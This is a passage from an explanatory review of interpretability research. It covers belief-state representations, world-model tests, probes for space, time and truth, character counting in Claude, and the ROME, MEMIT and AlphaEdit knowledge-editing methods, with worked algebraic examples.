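0.5 × 0.8 / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8

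The process may have switched since then, so the probability that it is in A now is

0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74

If the same symbol appears again, this probability rises to about 0.84. The formula with T⁽ˣ⁾ does both steps at once.

With three hidden states, every belief is a point in a triangle, and each corner stands for certainty about one state. For one such process, the beliefs that can occur form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at ever smaller scales. Shai and colleagues trained a small transformer on this process and fitted a linear regression to predict the correct beliefs from its final 64-dimensional stream. The fractal appeared in the regression's output, even when they fitted it on 20% of the data and tested it on the rest. When they paired the stream vectors with the wrong beliefs, the regression sent every point to the centre of the triangle, so regression alone doesn't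 produce the pattern.

A model that only predicts the next token could sometimes ignore differences between beliefs. In a second process, two random bits precede a third that is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. The first bit doesn't help to predict the second, but a model needs to remember it to predict the third. The researchers could not recover the beliefs from the final layer alone, but they could from all layers together. This makes sense because the final layer only has to support the next prediction, while earlier layers also supply information to later positions. The distances between the recovered beliefs matched the distances between the correct beliefs (R² = 0.95) much better than they matched the differences between next-token predictions (R² = 0.31).

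These regressions show that the beliefs are present but not that the model uses them. *Beliefs in Feedback* (Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues, 2026) tested whether it does, using pairs of simulated agents in which each agent's output is the other's input. The transformer saw both outputs. If beliefs about the two agents' hidden states start out independent, they stay independent, so a model can store them separately. Linear probes recovered both from different parts of the final stream, with R² of at least 0.992. Replacing the belief about one agent with the corresponding belief from another sequence closed about 98% of the gap between the model's predictions and the ideal predictions for the altered belief. The same method could not steer predictions for some other processes.

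Storing a separate belief about each agent takes far fewer dimensions than storing a joint belief about all of them. In a larger simulation, each agent had nine possible combinations of hidden state and pending output, so a joint belief about N agents needs 9ᴺ − 1 dimensions and separate beliefs need 8N. For five agents, that is 59,048 dimensions compared with 40. With three to five agents, the number of dimensions that accounted for most of the residual stream's variance was within one of the number expected for separate beliefs.

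Hiding one agent's outputs can make the process harder to represent, because the beliefs can no longer be separated. In one test, the ideal predictor needed about 22 dimensions instead of 8, and the transformers also used more. All these models were small, and the researchers knew the correct beliefs in advance, which is not yet possible for ordinary text.

### Is Othello-GPT a bag of heuristics?

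A model can represent a board by combining many local rules, each of which is right most of the time, rather than by following one neat procedure. In *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, an interim report on the forum LessWrong, jylin04 and colleagues argue that Othello-GPT does this. One rule applies when someone plays A4 while B4 and C4 are occupied. It shifts the representation of B4, C4 and D4 towards "yours", even if B4 or C4 is actually "mine", and later layers have to correct the mistake.

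The last step looks similar. In Othello, 1,036 patterns of discs each make a particular move legal. Some neurons respond to small groups of patterns that permit the same move, and together these neurons cover about 75% of the patterns with high accuracy. Other neurons respond mainly to the number of moves played, which helps because corner moves are rarely legal early in the game. The report doesn't rule out that the model also contains a more compact algorithm.

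In the comments, one reader points out that any fast parallel computation looks like a collection of local checks. Another notes that the network has few alternatives to this approach. Working out which discs flip requires the previous board, which depends on the board before that. A program could work through 60 moves in order, but the transformer has only eight layers, and the finished board at an earlier position becomes available too late to help compute the current one. One of the researchers agreed that the model may be close to the best its architecture allows.

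The heuristics count against the claim that the model has learned the game's rules in a compact form, but not against the claim that it represents the board, which the probes and edits support directly. They also give a reason to expect errors in unusual positions, where several heuristics may fail together.

### Good predictions without a coherent world

Tests of behaviour pose a more serious challenge. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) shows that predicting legal moves is weak evidence of a world model. In a version of Connect Four with seven columns and 1,000 rows, played until the board is full, a model that picks columns at random will make a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because columns are rarely full.

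They therefore look at longer continuations. If two sequences lead to the same state, a model should allow the same continuations after both. If they lead to different states, and a continuation is legal from only one of those states, the model should allow it only from that state. They call the first requirement compression and the second distinction.

They trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions through Manhattan, based on the start and end points of taxi rides. They trained some models on shortest routes and others on random walks.

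| Measure | Shortest routes | Random walks |
|---|---|---|
| Top prediction is a legal turn | About 100% | About 100% |
| Linear probe identifies the current intersection | 91% | 99% |
| Compression | 10% | 50% |
| Routes still valid when random legal turns replace 10% of the model's choices | 8% | 100% |

The first model usually found the shortest route between two places, but a few detours made it fail. Vafa and colleagues reconstructed a street map from the random-walk model's directions, and the map contained streets that could not exist. A map reconstructed from correct directions, with random errors added at the model's error rate, looked much more like Manhattan.

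Compression is a strict test, because a pair of routes fails if the model accepts even one continuation after one route and rejects it after the other. The random-walk model failed half the time but still handled detours. An incoherent map may therefore do little practical harm if training has covered enough unusual routes.

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) introduced a different test, the inductive bias probe, in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* Despite its name, it examines the model's outputs rather than its residual stream. Researchers fine-tune the model on a few examples of a new task whose answers depend only on the state, then check how it generalises. A model that relies on the state should give the same answer for two sequences that lead to the same state, and should often give different answers when the states differ.

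In the main experiment, a transformer trained on 10 million sequences of simulated planet positions predicted orbits almost perfectly, with R² above 0.9999. The researchers then fine-tuned it to predict the gravitational force on each planet and searched for a formula that fitted its answers. In Newton's law, the force is proportional to both masses and inversely proportional to the square of the distance. The search found a different, meaningless formula for each of five samples of solar systems. The same procedure recovered Newton's law from a model that received the true masses, positions and velocities.

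The comparison is somewhat unfair to the transformer, because a planet's own mass has almost no effect on its orbit. The model hardly needed to represent that mass to predict positions, but the force depends on it. This can't be the whole explanation, since most of the formulas also had no sensible dependence on distance. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) calls the cause of the failure unclear and looks for it in the assumptions built into the model. Vafa and colleagues mention an earlier network that did recover the law of gravity from orbits, but its designers had built Newton's laws of motion into it.

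Othello is the best place to compare these tests, because researchers have applied all of them to transformers trained on random games.

| Test | What it measures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | Whether a linear map can read the board from the stream | 99.6% of squares correct |
| Editing the stream | Whether the predicted moves follow a change to the board | 0.10 errors, compared with 2.72 without the edit |
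| Compression and distinction | Whether the moves allowed later depend on the board alone | 98% for compression, at least 99% for distinction |
| Inductive bias probe | Whether the model generalises by board when it learns a new task | Scores of 0.70 and 0.62, compared with 0.71 and 0.84 for an untrained network |

The first three results all indicate that the model tracks the board and uses it to predict moves. But the same model, when trained on about 140,000 championship games, scored 0% for compression, and replacing 10% of its moves with other legal ones left only 5% of its games valid. Skilled games expose a model to fewer kinds of position than random games do, much as shortest routes cover less of a city than random walks.

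The last result is consistent with the others, because fine-tuning favours the features that fit the new examples most easily, and these may not be the board even if the residual stream represents it. Vafa and colleagues found that models tended to treat different boards alike when the boards allowed the same next moves. A model they fine-tuned to output the board often got some squares wrong, but the legal moves on its incorrect board were frequently the same as those on the true board.

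## Do models trained on ordinary text represent places, times and situations?

A program can compute the true state of an Othello game, but not that of the world most text describes. For places and dates, though, reference works list the true values, such as the coordinates of cities and the years in which people died. *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (Gurnee and Tegmark, 2023) used such lists to look for a literal map and timeline in Llama 2.

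### A map and a timeline in Llama 2

They ran each name through the model, recorded the residual stream at the name's last token, and trained linear probes to predict latitude and longitude, or a date. The table gives the results for names the probes weren't trained on, using the residual stream 60% of the way through the network. R² is the share of the variation in the true values that a probe accounts for.

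| What the probe predicts | Names | R², 7B model | R², 70B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location of places worldwide | 39,585 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Location of places in the United States | 29,997 | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| Location of places in New York City | 19,838 | 0.22 | 0.36 |
| Year of death of historical figures | 37,539 | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| Release date of songs, films and books | 31,321 | 0.79 | 0.89 |
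| Date of news headlines | 28,389 | 0.56 | 0.75 |

Probe accuracy rose through the first half of the layers and then levelled off. Nonlinear probes did little better than linear ones. Asking the model for the location first made hardly any difference, but putting ten random tokens before the name made the probes noticeably worse.

A probe can produce a good map even if the model doesn't represent where places are. Suppose the residual stream contains a direction for each country, such as "in France" or "in Japan", but nothing about where the countries are. A latitude probe can give the France direction a weight of 46 and the Japan direction a weight of 36, which puts every French place at the latitude of central France. The probe learned these latitudes from its training labels and got only each place's country from the model.

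Gurnee and Tegmark left one country at a time out of the probe's training. For each place, they measured error as the share of places whose predicted positions were closer to its true location than its own prediction was. Random guessing gives an error of 0.5. Leaving out a country raised the 70B model's error from 0.07 to 0.16. Leaving out a century hardly affected the error for the dates of historical figures, but leaving out a borough of New York brought the error to 0.43. The probe usually put a missing country in roughly the right direction but not in the right place. Gurnee and Tegmark call this weak evidence, since activation directions that represent regions larger than a country could produce the same result.

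Their evidence that the model uses the map is weaker still. In the 7B model, they set one neuron that tracks release dates to a range of values, and this changed the decade the model predicted for a famous song, film and book. The prompts ended in "was written in 19", so the neuron may only promote certain digits. They also switched off single neurons that track location and listed the ten contexts where predictions worsened most. For one neuron, these included phrases such as "one of the oldest cities in", where the next word was "Europe". Switching off a neuron that tracks European things rather than coordinates would have the same effect. They did not test whether moving a city along the latitude direction changed the model's answers about it.

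### Could word statistics produce the same map?

Places in the same region share languages, foods and weather, so similar words appear around their names. Word2Vec gives each word one fixed vector, based on the words that tend to appear near it. In *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?*, Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard (2021) found that Word2Vec often predicted city coordinates with less error than BERT or GPT-2. Gurnee and Tegmark attributed this result to the small size of the language models.

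*World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026) repeated the comparison on Gurnee and Tegmark's data. One baseline averages the fixed GloVe vectors of the words in a name. Another, Wikipedia2Vec, has a fixed vector for each Wikipedia article, so it distinguishes people or places that share a name.

| Source of the vectors | R², latitude and longitude | Median error | R², year of death | Median error |
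|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, words averaged | 0.48 and 0.55 | 3,480 km | 0.54 | 175 years |
| Wikipedia2Vec, one vector per article | 0.79 and 0.79 | 2,448 km | 0.80 | 109 years |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.89 and 0.90 | 758 km | 0.82 | 84 years |

Llama is clearly better at placing cities, but R² overstates how detailed its map is. Assigning every place the average coordinates of its country gives an R² of 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude, which is higher than Llama's. Within countries, Llama's predictions correlated only 0.35 with true latitude and 0.23 with true longitude. When Barenholtz left out whole continents, every method did worse than guessing the average position.

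The comparison is limited because the article vectors come from Wikipedia, which is also the source of the place names, and each vector belongs to a specific article, so there is no ambiguity about which Paris is meant. Llama 2 7B was the largest language model in the test, so a newer model might represent locations more precisely. *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings* (2026) reports that current embedding models also contain reliable information about time and place, but the objection is about where such information comes from.

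Claims that models represent what characters feel face the same problem. Sofroniew and colleagues found emotion directions in Claude Sonnet 4.5 using stories that never name the emotion. But a story that avoids the word "grief" can still use other words associated with grief. On similar stories, Barenholtz's averaged word vectors identified the right emotion out of twelve 41–51% of the time, compared with 8% for guessing.

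Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, explain mathematically why word statistics contain maps. Let Pᵢ be how often word i appears, and Pᵢⱼ how often words i and j appear near each other. They assume that

Pᵢⱼ = PᵢPⱼ C(distance between i and j)

where the distance is in time or space, and the function C falls as the distance grows. For the twelve months, the table of C values has a special form, in which each row is the row above shifted by one place. Word2Vec and similar methods store the strongest patterns in such a table, and here these patterns are sine and cosine waves. The slowest pair gives month m the coordinates

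(cos 2πm/12, sin 2πm/12)

which puts the months on a circle. For places, the strongest patterns are slow waves across the map, and a linear probe can add them up to recover approximate coordinates. Karkada and colleagues found the predicted shapes in word vectors and inside large language models. The circle survived even when they removed all the statistics on pairs of months, because words such as "ski" and "beach" still tie each month to a season.

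A map that comes from word statistics can still be a map, since words for nearby places appear together because the places are close. But decoding alone can't distinguish a model that reasons with positions from one that only stores associations. Researchers can also study a quantity that fixed associations can't supply, or change the representation and check that the output changes to match. On the first test, Llama's map does only slightly better than fixed associations, apart from its smaller errors in kilometres, and researchers have barely tried the second on it. Barenholtz suggests using texts that describe a place or date in a way that conflicts with its name.

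### Days and months on a circle

The simplest form of the linear representation hypothesis fits the days of the week poorly, because arranging them along a single direction would put Sunday far from Monday. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found days and months arranged in circles in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. They also reported that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use the circles to answer questions such as which day comes two days after Monday, and that the circles represent time continuously.

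Evidence has weakened the claim that the weekday circle is continuous. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, moved a vector in Llama 3.1 8B around the circle in equal steps, starting in an early layer. The output hardly changed near each day and changed abruptly between days. The vectors the model produced on ordinary text also clustered around the seven days, with almost none in between.

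The model represents the time of day nearly at right angles to the circle, rather than in the gaps between weekdays. Moving a vector halfway from Wednesday to Thursday had almost no effect on the hour the model predicted for "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". A change of the same size along a direction outside the circle, taken from the difference between late and early times, moved the prediction by one to two hours.

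Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, also question what the circles are for. To find the month six months after August, Llama 3.1 8B adds 6 and 8 at layer 18 to get 14, and later layers convert 14 to February, rather than moving six steps around a twelve-month circle. The month circle is present at the word "August", but at the last position, where the addition happens, a circle for the answer appears only around layers 22 to 25.

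To test this, they patched the relevant part of the stream from "6+8=" into questions about months, and the model tended to answer "February". Patching in the opposite direction, from the August question into an unrelated sum, made the model output 14. Across all the month questions, this worked more than 60% of the time, counting answers that were too high by exactly 100. The same 28 neurons do the addition for months, weekdays, hours and plain numbers.

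Both groups may be right about the circles, because changing the circle at "August" could change which number enters the sum. But word statistics would produce a circle anyway, so finding one is poor evidence of how a model calculates. The intermediate 14 is much better evidence, because it appears nowhere in the question and moving it between tasks changes the answer as predicted.

### Counting characters in a line

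In the J-lens experiments, Claude Sonnet 4.5 broke lines at the right width although no number words appeared in the lens. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, had traced how an earlier model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, does this. The model receives tokens, not characters, so it has to work out the length of each line.

The residual stream's averages for each character count from 1 to 150 form a curve that twists through six dimensions, even though a linear probe predicts the number of characters so far with an R² of 0.985. A single straight direction would have to be very long to keep 150 counts apart, and normalisation removes length, whereas a curve can keep them apart at a similar distance from the origin.

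The model decides whether to break a line in several steps:

1. Attention heads in the first two layers estimate the count from the number of tokens since the last line break and the lengths of those tokens.
2. At each line break, the stream also contains the width of the line that has just ended.
3. Other heads, called boundary heads, compare the current count with that width and so estimate how many characters are left.
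4. Late in the network, the model compares this estimate with the length of the word it is about to write. If the word is too long, it predicts a line break.

The third step depends on the curve. An attention head scores a match with a dot product. On a straight line, the dot product is the count times the width, which is largest when both are large. On a circle, the head can first rotate the count forward by, say, five characters, so that the score peaks when exactly five characters are left. The table uses a circle with two degrees per character.

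| Characters so far | Line width | Score on a straight line | Score on a circle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 50 | 2,250 | 1.00 |
| 20 | 50 | 1,000 | 0.64 |
| 45 | 100 | 4,500 | −0.17 |

The straight line gives the highest score to the last case, where 55 characters are left. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, several boundary heads rotate the curve by different amounts, and together they estimate the remaining space more precisely than any one could alone.

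Gurnee and colleagues tested whether the model uses its character count by altering it. When they removed the count's six dimensions from an early layer, predictions got much worse only where the next token was a line break. They then took a prompt with 42 characters so far on a 50-character line, where the next word, "aluminum", didn't fit. In those six dimensions, they replaced the average vector for 42 with the average vector for another count, and this changed whether the model broke the line.

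They also used their account to disrupt the model's line breaking. In files that record changes to code, the string "@@" can mark a new place to count from. When they inserted it into ordinary text, heads that normally attend to the previous line break also attended to "@@", and the model became much less likely to break the line. Most of the 180 two-character strings they tried had only a moderate effect.

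This work is stronger evidence against the word-statistics objection than the map is. The same word can appear at any point in a line, so the count can't come from a fixed association with the word, and the output changes when the count changes. It is less clear how widely the result applies. *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* compares open models on the same task and finds that size alone doesn't determine how well they do it.

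### Following a changing situation

Models may update a representation of the situation as they process a story or a set of instructions, where the things described move and change. Li, Nye and Andreas found in 2021 that linear probes can read the changing properties and relations of entities from a model's activations at different points in a text, as Gurnee and Tegmark note in their review of earlier work.

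*Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* (2025) tests whether models represent where objects are relative to each other. The researchers found directions for relations such as "above" and "left of", and added them to the stream at the last position before the model answered. The answer changed as intended in all 100 trials for "above", "below" and "left", but in only 62 for "in front" and 5 for "behind". Because the change was made so late, it may have directly made the word "above" more likely instead of changing where the model represented the object.

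*Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (Tang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tests models on texts about objects in seven boxes. A text might say that the peach is in Box 1 and the jar in Box 2, then give instructions such as "Put the watch into Box 1" and "Remove the jar from Box 2". It ends with "Box 1 contains the", which the model has to complete. The placements are arbitrary, so general word associations don't help the model.

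At the last token, probes on CodeLlama 13B predicted whether an object was in the box being asked about with nearly 90% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. Probes for the location of every object were right less than 30% of the time on objects the text had mentioned. The model therefore seems to gather the contents of one box when asked about it, rather than keep an up-to-date record of all the boxes. If the model worked through the instructions in order, probes should find earlier contents of that box in earlier layers, but they did not.

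The model removes objects using what Tang and colleagues call a remove tag. Probes could detect this tag at both the object's name and the box number. Erasing it from the name in an early layer made the model list the removed object again, but erasing it from the box number did not, so the model doesn't use the tag there for removal.

A tag on the object alone doesn't specify which box the object left, so Tang and colleagues predicted that the model would sometimes leave out an object that should still be in a box. They wrote three kinds of text to test this. The usual test could not reveal this error because each object appears in only one box.

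| Instruction | Object wrongly missing, CodeLlama 13B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the hat from a box that doesn't contain it | 84% | 49% |
| Remove the pill from one of two boxes that contain a pill | 56% | 27% |
| Remove the peach, then put it in another box | 62% | 1% |

Erasing the tag at the best layer brought the object back in 59–74% of the failures of the first two kinds. It fixed only 24% of CodeLlama's failures of the third kind, where the model also has to get the order of the instructions right.

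These results meet both parts of the objection, because associations can't supply the answer and the intervention changes it. They reveal a shortcut that usually gives the right contents, much like the local rules in Othello-GPT. The larger model makes fewer of these mistakes, so the shortcut may matter less in current models.

### Is there a direction for truth?

Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark presented evidence in 2023 that language models represent the truth or falsehood of statements along a linear direction, and that this direction carries over to new topics and sentence structures. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, examined how far the direction carries over in four Llama and Gemma models.

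In Llama 3.1 8B, probes trained on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" classified that kind of statement almost perfectly from layer 4 onward. But between layers 4 and 10, they got negated statements such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia" almost exactly backwards, rating true ones as false. A probe that only detected whether a city and a country belong together would make the same mistake, so word associations could explain the direction the probes found in those layers.

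In the middle layers, the same kind of probe handled negated statements well, which a simple match between city and country can't explain. An earlier study had concluded that representing truth takes two dimensions, a general one and one that reverses under negation. Poulis and colleagues found the two about equally strong at layer 12, the layer that study had examined. The reversing dimension was stronger in earlier layers and the general one in later layers, so the two dimensions look like a stage in the computation.

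The truth direction emerged much later in the network for sums such as "37 + 15 = 52" and for statements that require counting, such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany" followed by five names. Probes trained on simple facts became unreliable on statements that take intermediate results to judge. Telling the model to judge whether a statement is correct also changed the direction, and could help the probes work on other factual statements.

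*Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) is more optimistic about generalisation but disputes that every model has a consistent truth direction. Poulis and colleagues note that its probes did well on simple logical changes to a statement but less well on broad question sets, where it is hard to tell whether unfamiliar subjects, ambiguous questions or harder reasoning caused the drop. Their own tests vary the number of reasoning steps while keeping the subject the same, which makes harder reasoning the likelier cause. But these tests measure only how well probes separate true statements from false ones, so they don't show whether the model uses the truth direction when it answers.

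## How is a stored fact located and rewritten?

Patching changes a vector during a single run, whereas knowledge editing changes the weights, so that the model gives a different answer about a chosen fact every time. One family of methods searches for the place where the model recalls the fact, then rewrites the weights there. Much of this work goes back to *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022), which introduced a search method, causal tracing, and an editing method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME).

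### Causal tracing

Causal tracing is activation patching with noise in place of a second prompt. GPT-2 XL should complete "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle". Adding random noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens lowers the probability of "Seattle". Causal tracing then puts back the clean stream vector at one position and layer. The resulting rise in probability is that vector's effect. Repeating this for every position and layer shows which vectors restore the answer.

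Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL predicted correctly. The noise lowered the average probability of the correct answer from 27.0% to 8.5%. Restoring the vector at the subject's last token after layer 15 of 48 recovered 8.7 percentage points, almost half of the loss. This was the new finding. Restoring vectors from late layers at the end of the prompt also had large effects, as expected.

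The researchers also restored MLP and attention writes separately. Restoring a single write had almost no effect, so they restored ten neighbouring layers at a time. At the subject's last token, MLP writes recovered up to 6.6 points and attention writes only 1.6. In another test, they restored a clean stream vector but held the MLP writes at that position at their corrupted values. Vectors from the lowest layers then lost their effect, while those from higher layers mostly kept it. The low-layer vectors therefore seem to matter because middle-layer MLPs turn the subject's name into information about the subject. Geva and colleagues later reached a similar conclusion by blocking attention.

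The map shows a region rather than a single layer, because each MLP result covers ten layers. It is also an average, and there are exceptions, such as the headquarters of Mitsubishi Electric, where the decisive token was "Mitsubishi" rather than "Electric". Patching alone can't show that the weights there store the fact, so the researchers then changed the weights.

### The MLP as a memory

ROME edits the second of the two matrices in one MLP, the output matrix W. In the key-value account of MLPs described earlier, each neuron is one entry in a memory. ROME instead treats the layer's full list of neuron activations as a single key k, which W turns into the value Wk that the MLP writes to the stream. *KnowledgeDebugger* (Benz, Stöpler and colleagues, 2026) explains this difference. In GPT-2 XL, a key has 6,400 numbers and a value has 1,600.

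Suppose we want the model to respond that the Space Needle is in Paris. We need a key for the Space Needle, a value that makes the model output "Paris", and a change to W that maps the key to the value.

Meng and colleagues compute the key by placing the subject's name after several short random texts and averaging the neuron activations at the name's last token. Averaging makes the edit less dependent on the words that come before the name.

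To find the value, they keep the weights fixed and use gradient descent to search for a vector v that makes the model complete the prompt with "Paris" when v replaces the MLP's output at the subject's last token. The search also penalises changes to what the model predicts after "The Space Needle is a", so that the model still describes the Space Needle as the same kind of thing.

The change to W then follows from algebra. Let the columns of K be the keys already in the memory and the columns of V their values. If W stores these pairs with the smallest possible squared error, it satisfies

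WKKᵀ = VKᵀ

The new matrix Ŵ should also keep that error as small as possible, but it must return exactly v for the key k. Minimising the error under the constraint Ŵk = v adds one term, with an unknown vector Λ:

ŴKKᵀ = VKᵀ + Λkᵀ

Subtracting the first equation from the second and writing C for KKᵀ gives

Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ

Multiplying both sides by k and using Ŵk = v determines Λ, and the result is the ROME update:

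Ŵ = W + (v − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

The first factor, v − Wk, is the difference between the new value v and the old output Wk. The second is a row vector that determines which keys trigger the correction. A column times a row is a matrix of rank one, which gives the method its name.

C shows which keys are common, since its entry for two neurons is large if they are often strongly active together. Multiplying by C⁻¹ turns the update away from the directions of common keys. Nobody has a list of the keys a model has stored, so Meng and colleagues estimated C from 100,000 token positions in Wikipedia articles, using all kinds of words, not just names. Only the relative sizes of C's entries matter, because its overall scale cancels out of the formula.

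The derivation assumes that training left W as the best least-squares memory. This is an idealisation, since training never solved the least-squares problem directly. If the assumption is false, the updated matrix still returns v for k, but the update may not keep the error on other keys as small as possible.

### A worked edit

Let W and C both be the 2 × 2 identity matrix, so the memory returns every key unchanged. We give the key k = (1, 0) the new value v = (0, 3). The old output was (1, 0), so v − Wk = (−1, 3). With C equal to the identity, the row vector is (1, 0) and the denominator is 1. The update is therefore

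[[−1, 0], [3, 0]]

and W becomes [[0, 0], [3, 1]]. The key (1, 0) now returns (0, 3), as intended. The key (0, 1) is perpendicular to it and still returns (0, 1). But (0.6, 0.8), which used to return (0.6, 0.8), now returns (0, 2.6).

The edit has leaked to a key that nobody meant to change. For any key q, the output moves by

(v − Wk) × (C⁻¹k)ᵀq / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

The key q = (0.6, 0.8) receives 60% of the correction. If the Space Needle's key overlaps with the keys of other Seattle landmarks, an edit that moves the Space Needle to Paris will push those landmarks towards Paris too.

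A more realistic C can reduce the leak. Suppose the sample of text contains (1, 0) and (0, 1) once each and (0.6, 0.8) nine times. Then C = [[4.24, 4.32], [4.32, 6.76]], and the same edit gives different results:

| Key | Output before the edit | After, C is the identity | After, (0.6, 0.8) is common |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (0, 3) | (0, 3) |
| (0.6, 0.8) | (0.6, 0.8) | (0, 2.6) | (0.51, 1.07) |
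| (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0.64, −0.92) |

The common key now receives only 9% of the correction, but the rare key (0, 1), which the first edit did not affect, changes a lot. In two dimensions, an edit that changes the common key less has to change the rare key more. When a key has 6,400 numbers, an edit can avoid many common keys at once, though not every key a prompt might produce.

### The first results

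To measure leaks, Meng and colleagues built CounterFact, a set of 21,919 false statements to insert. It tests each edit on the statement itself, on paraphrases, and on neighbours, which are other subjects that share the original answer. For statements and paraphrases, the table gives the percentage of cases in which GPT-2 XL gave the new answer a higher probability than the true one. For neighbours, whose answers should not change, it gives the percentage in which the true answer remained more probable.

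| Method | Statement | Paraphrases | Neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
| Fine-tuning with a limit on weight changes | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |

Fine-tuning either spread the new answer to neighbouring subjects or failed on many paraphrases, while ROME mostly avoided both problems. The scoring is lenient, though, because an edit passes if the new answer is more probable than the old one, for example 2% versus 1%, even if the model would output something else.

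The researchers also tried editing at other layers and positions. Edits worked best at the subject's last token and carried over to paraphrases best around layer 18, close to the peak they had found for MLP writes using causal tracing. They took this agreement as evidence that the middle MLPs store facts.

Fine-tuning the attention weights of a late layer to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome made the model complete the training prompt with "Rome". But when asked what the Eiffel Tower is, the model called it a symbol of France and mentioned Paris. After a ROME edit, the model called the tower the symbol of Rome and placed it across from St. Peter's Basilica. However, even ROME changes a fact in only one direction. Editing what the model says about the Space Needle does not change what it names as Seattle's landmark, which takes a second edit.

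### Many edits at once

ROME inserts one fact at a time, and in GPT-J its results began to deteriorate by 32 successive edits. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, developed MEMIT to insert thousands of facts together. It spreads each fact over several MLPs, which is possible because the residual stream is a sum. In GPT-J they used layers 3 to 8:

1. For each fact, search for a vector z that produces the new answer when it replaces the stream at the subject's last token after layer 8.
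2. Edit the MLP in layer 3 so that its write supplies about a sixth of the difference between the present stream and z.
3. Run the edited model again and make layer 4 supply a fifth of what is still missing. Continue in this way until layer 8 supplies the remainder.

Within each layer, MEMIT calculates one update for the whole batch:

Δ = RK₁ᵀ(C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

The columns of K₁ are the keys of the new facts, and the columns of R are the changes their values need. C₀ is the same kind of matrix as C, multiplied by a weight that sets how strongly the edit protects old keys. Unlike the scale of C in ROME, the scale of C₀ does not cancel out of the formula, so the choice of weight affects the edit.

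*A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) describes ROME and MEMIT as solving two versions of one problem. ROME must return the new value exactly, whereas MEMIT minimises the sum of the errors on new and old facts, weighted equally. In the worked example, with C₀ equal to the identity, a single MEMIT update moves the output for the key (1, 0) only halfway to its new value, to (0.5, 1.5) instead of (0, 3). The leak to (0.6, 0.8) is also half as large. This compromise lets MEMIT store many facts, though each less exactly. With only a few edits, ROME did slightly better than MEMIT on paraphrases.

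With 10,000 edits, the difference in GPT-J was large. The scores are the same three as before:

| Method | Statement | Paraphrases | Neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 15.2 | 17.7 | 83.5 |
| Fine-tuning | 99.4 | 77.0 | 46.9 |
| ROME, one edit after another | 50.2 | 50.4 | 50.2 |
| MEMIT | 98.9 | 88.6 | 73.7 |

ROME scored about 50% on all three tests, which is what choosing at random between the old and new answers would give. Fine-tuning scored well on the inserted statements, but Meng and colleagues found that the fine-tuned model could no longer generate usable text.

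### Keeping edits away from other keys

MEMIT still trades old facts against new ones, and the damage can build up when batches follow one another. Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, tried to remove the trade-off. They allow only updates that have no effect on a set of preserved keys K₀, which they collect from 100,000 facts taken from Wikipedia. If ΔK₀ = 0, then

(W + Δ)K₀ = WK₀

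and the matrix returns the same values for those keys as before. Such updates exist if there are directions that no preserved key uses, which make up the null space. AlphaEdit finds them from the eigenvectors of K₀K₀ᵀ, a matrix much like C. Eigenvectors with large eigenvalues point in directions that preserved keys use heavily. The method discards these, puts the rest in a matrix U, and computes the projection P = UUᵀ. Multiplying an update by P removes any part that would act on the preserved keys.

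The full update also has to protect facts from earlier batches, whose keys form the matrix Kₚ:

Δ = RK₁ᵀP(KₚKₚᵀP + K₁K₁ᵀP + I)⁻¹

The identity matrix I comes from a penalty on large updates. In the worked example, if (0.6, 0.8) is the only preserved key and we leave out that penalty, the projection P is [[0.64, −0.48], [−0.48, 0.36]] and W becomes [[0, 0.75], [3, −1.25]]. The new W maps (1, 0) to (0, 3) and (0.6, 0.8) to itself. It maps (0, 1), which is not a preserved key, to (0.75, −1.25). If we also preserve (0, 1), the preserved keys span the whole plane, P becomes zero, and no edit is possible.

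With real keys, eigenvalues are rarely exactly zero, so Fang and colleagues count every direction with an eigenvalue below 0.01 as unused. Preserved keys may still extend slightly in those directions, and keys outside the sample may extend further.

They inserted 2,000 CounterFact statements in batches of 100:

| Model | Method | Statement | Paraphrases | Neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | No edit | 7.9 | 10.6 | 89.5 |
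| Llama 3 8B | MEMIT | 65.7 | 64.7 | 51.6 |
| Llama 3 8B | AlphaEdit | 98.9 | 94.2 | 67.9 |
| GPT-J | No edit | 16.2 | 18.6 | 83.1 |
| GPT-J | MEMIT | 98.6 | 95.5 | 63.6 |
| GPT-J | AlphaEdit | 99.8 | 96.4 | 75.5 |

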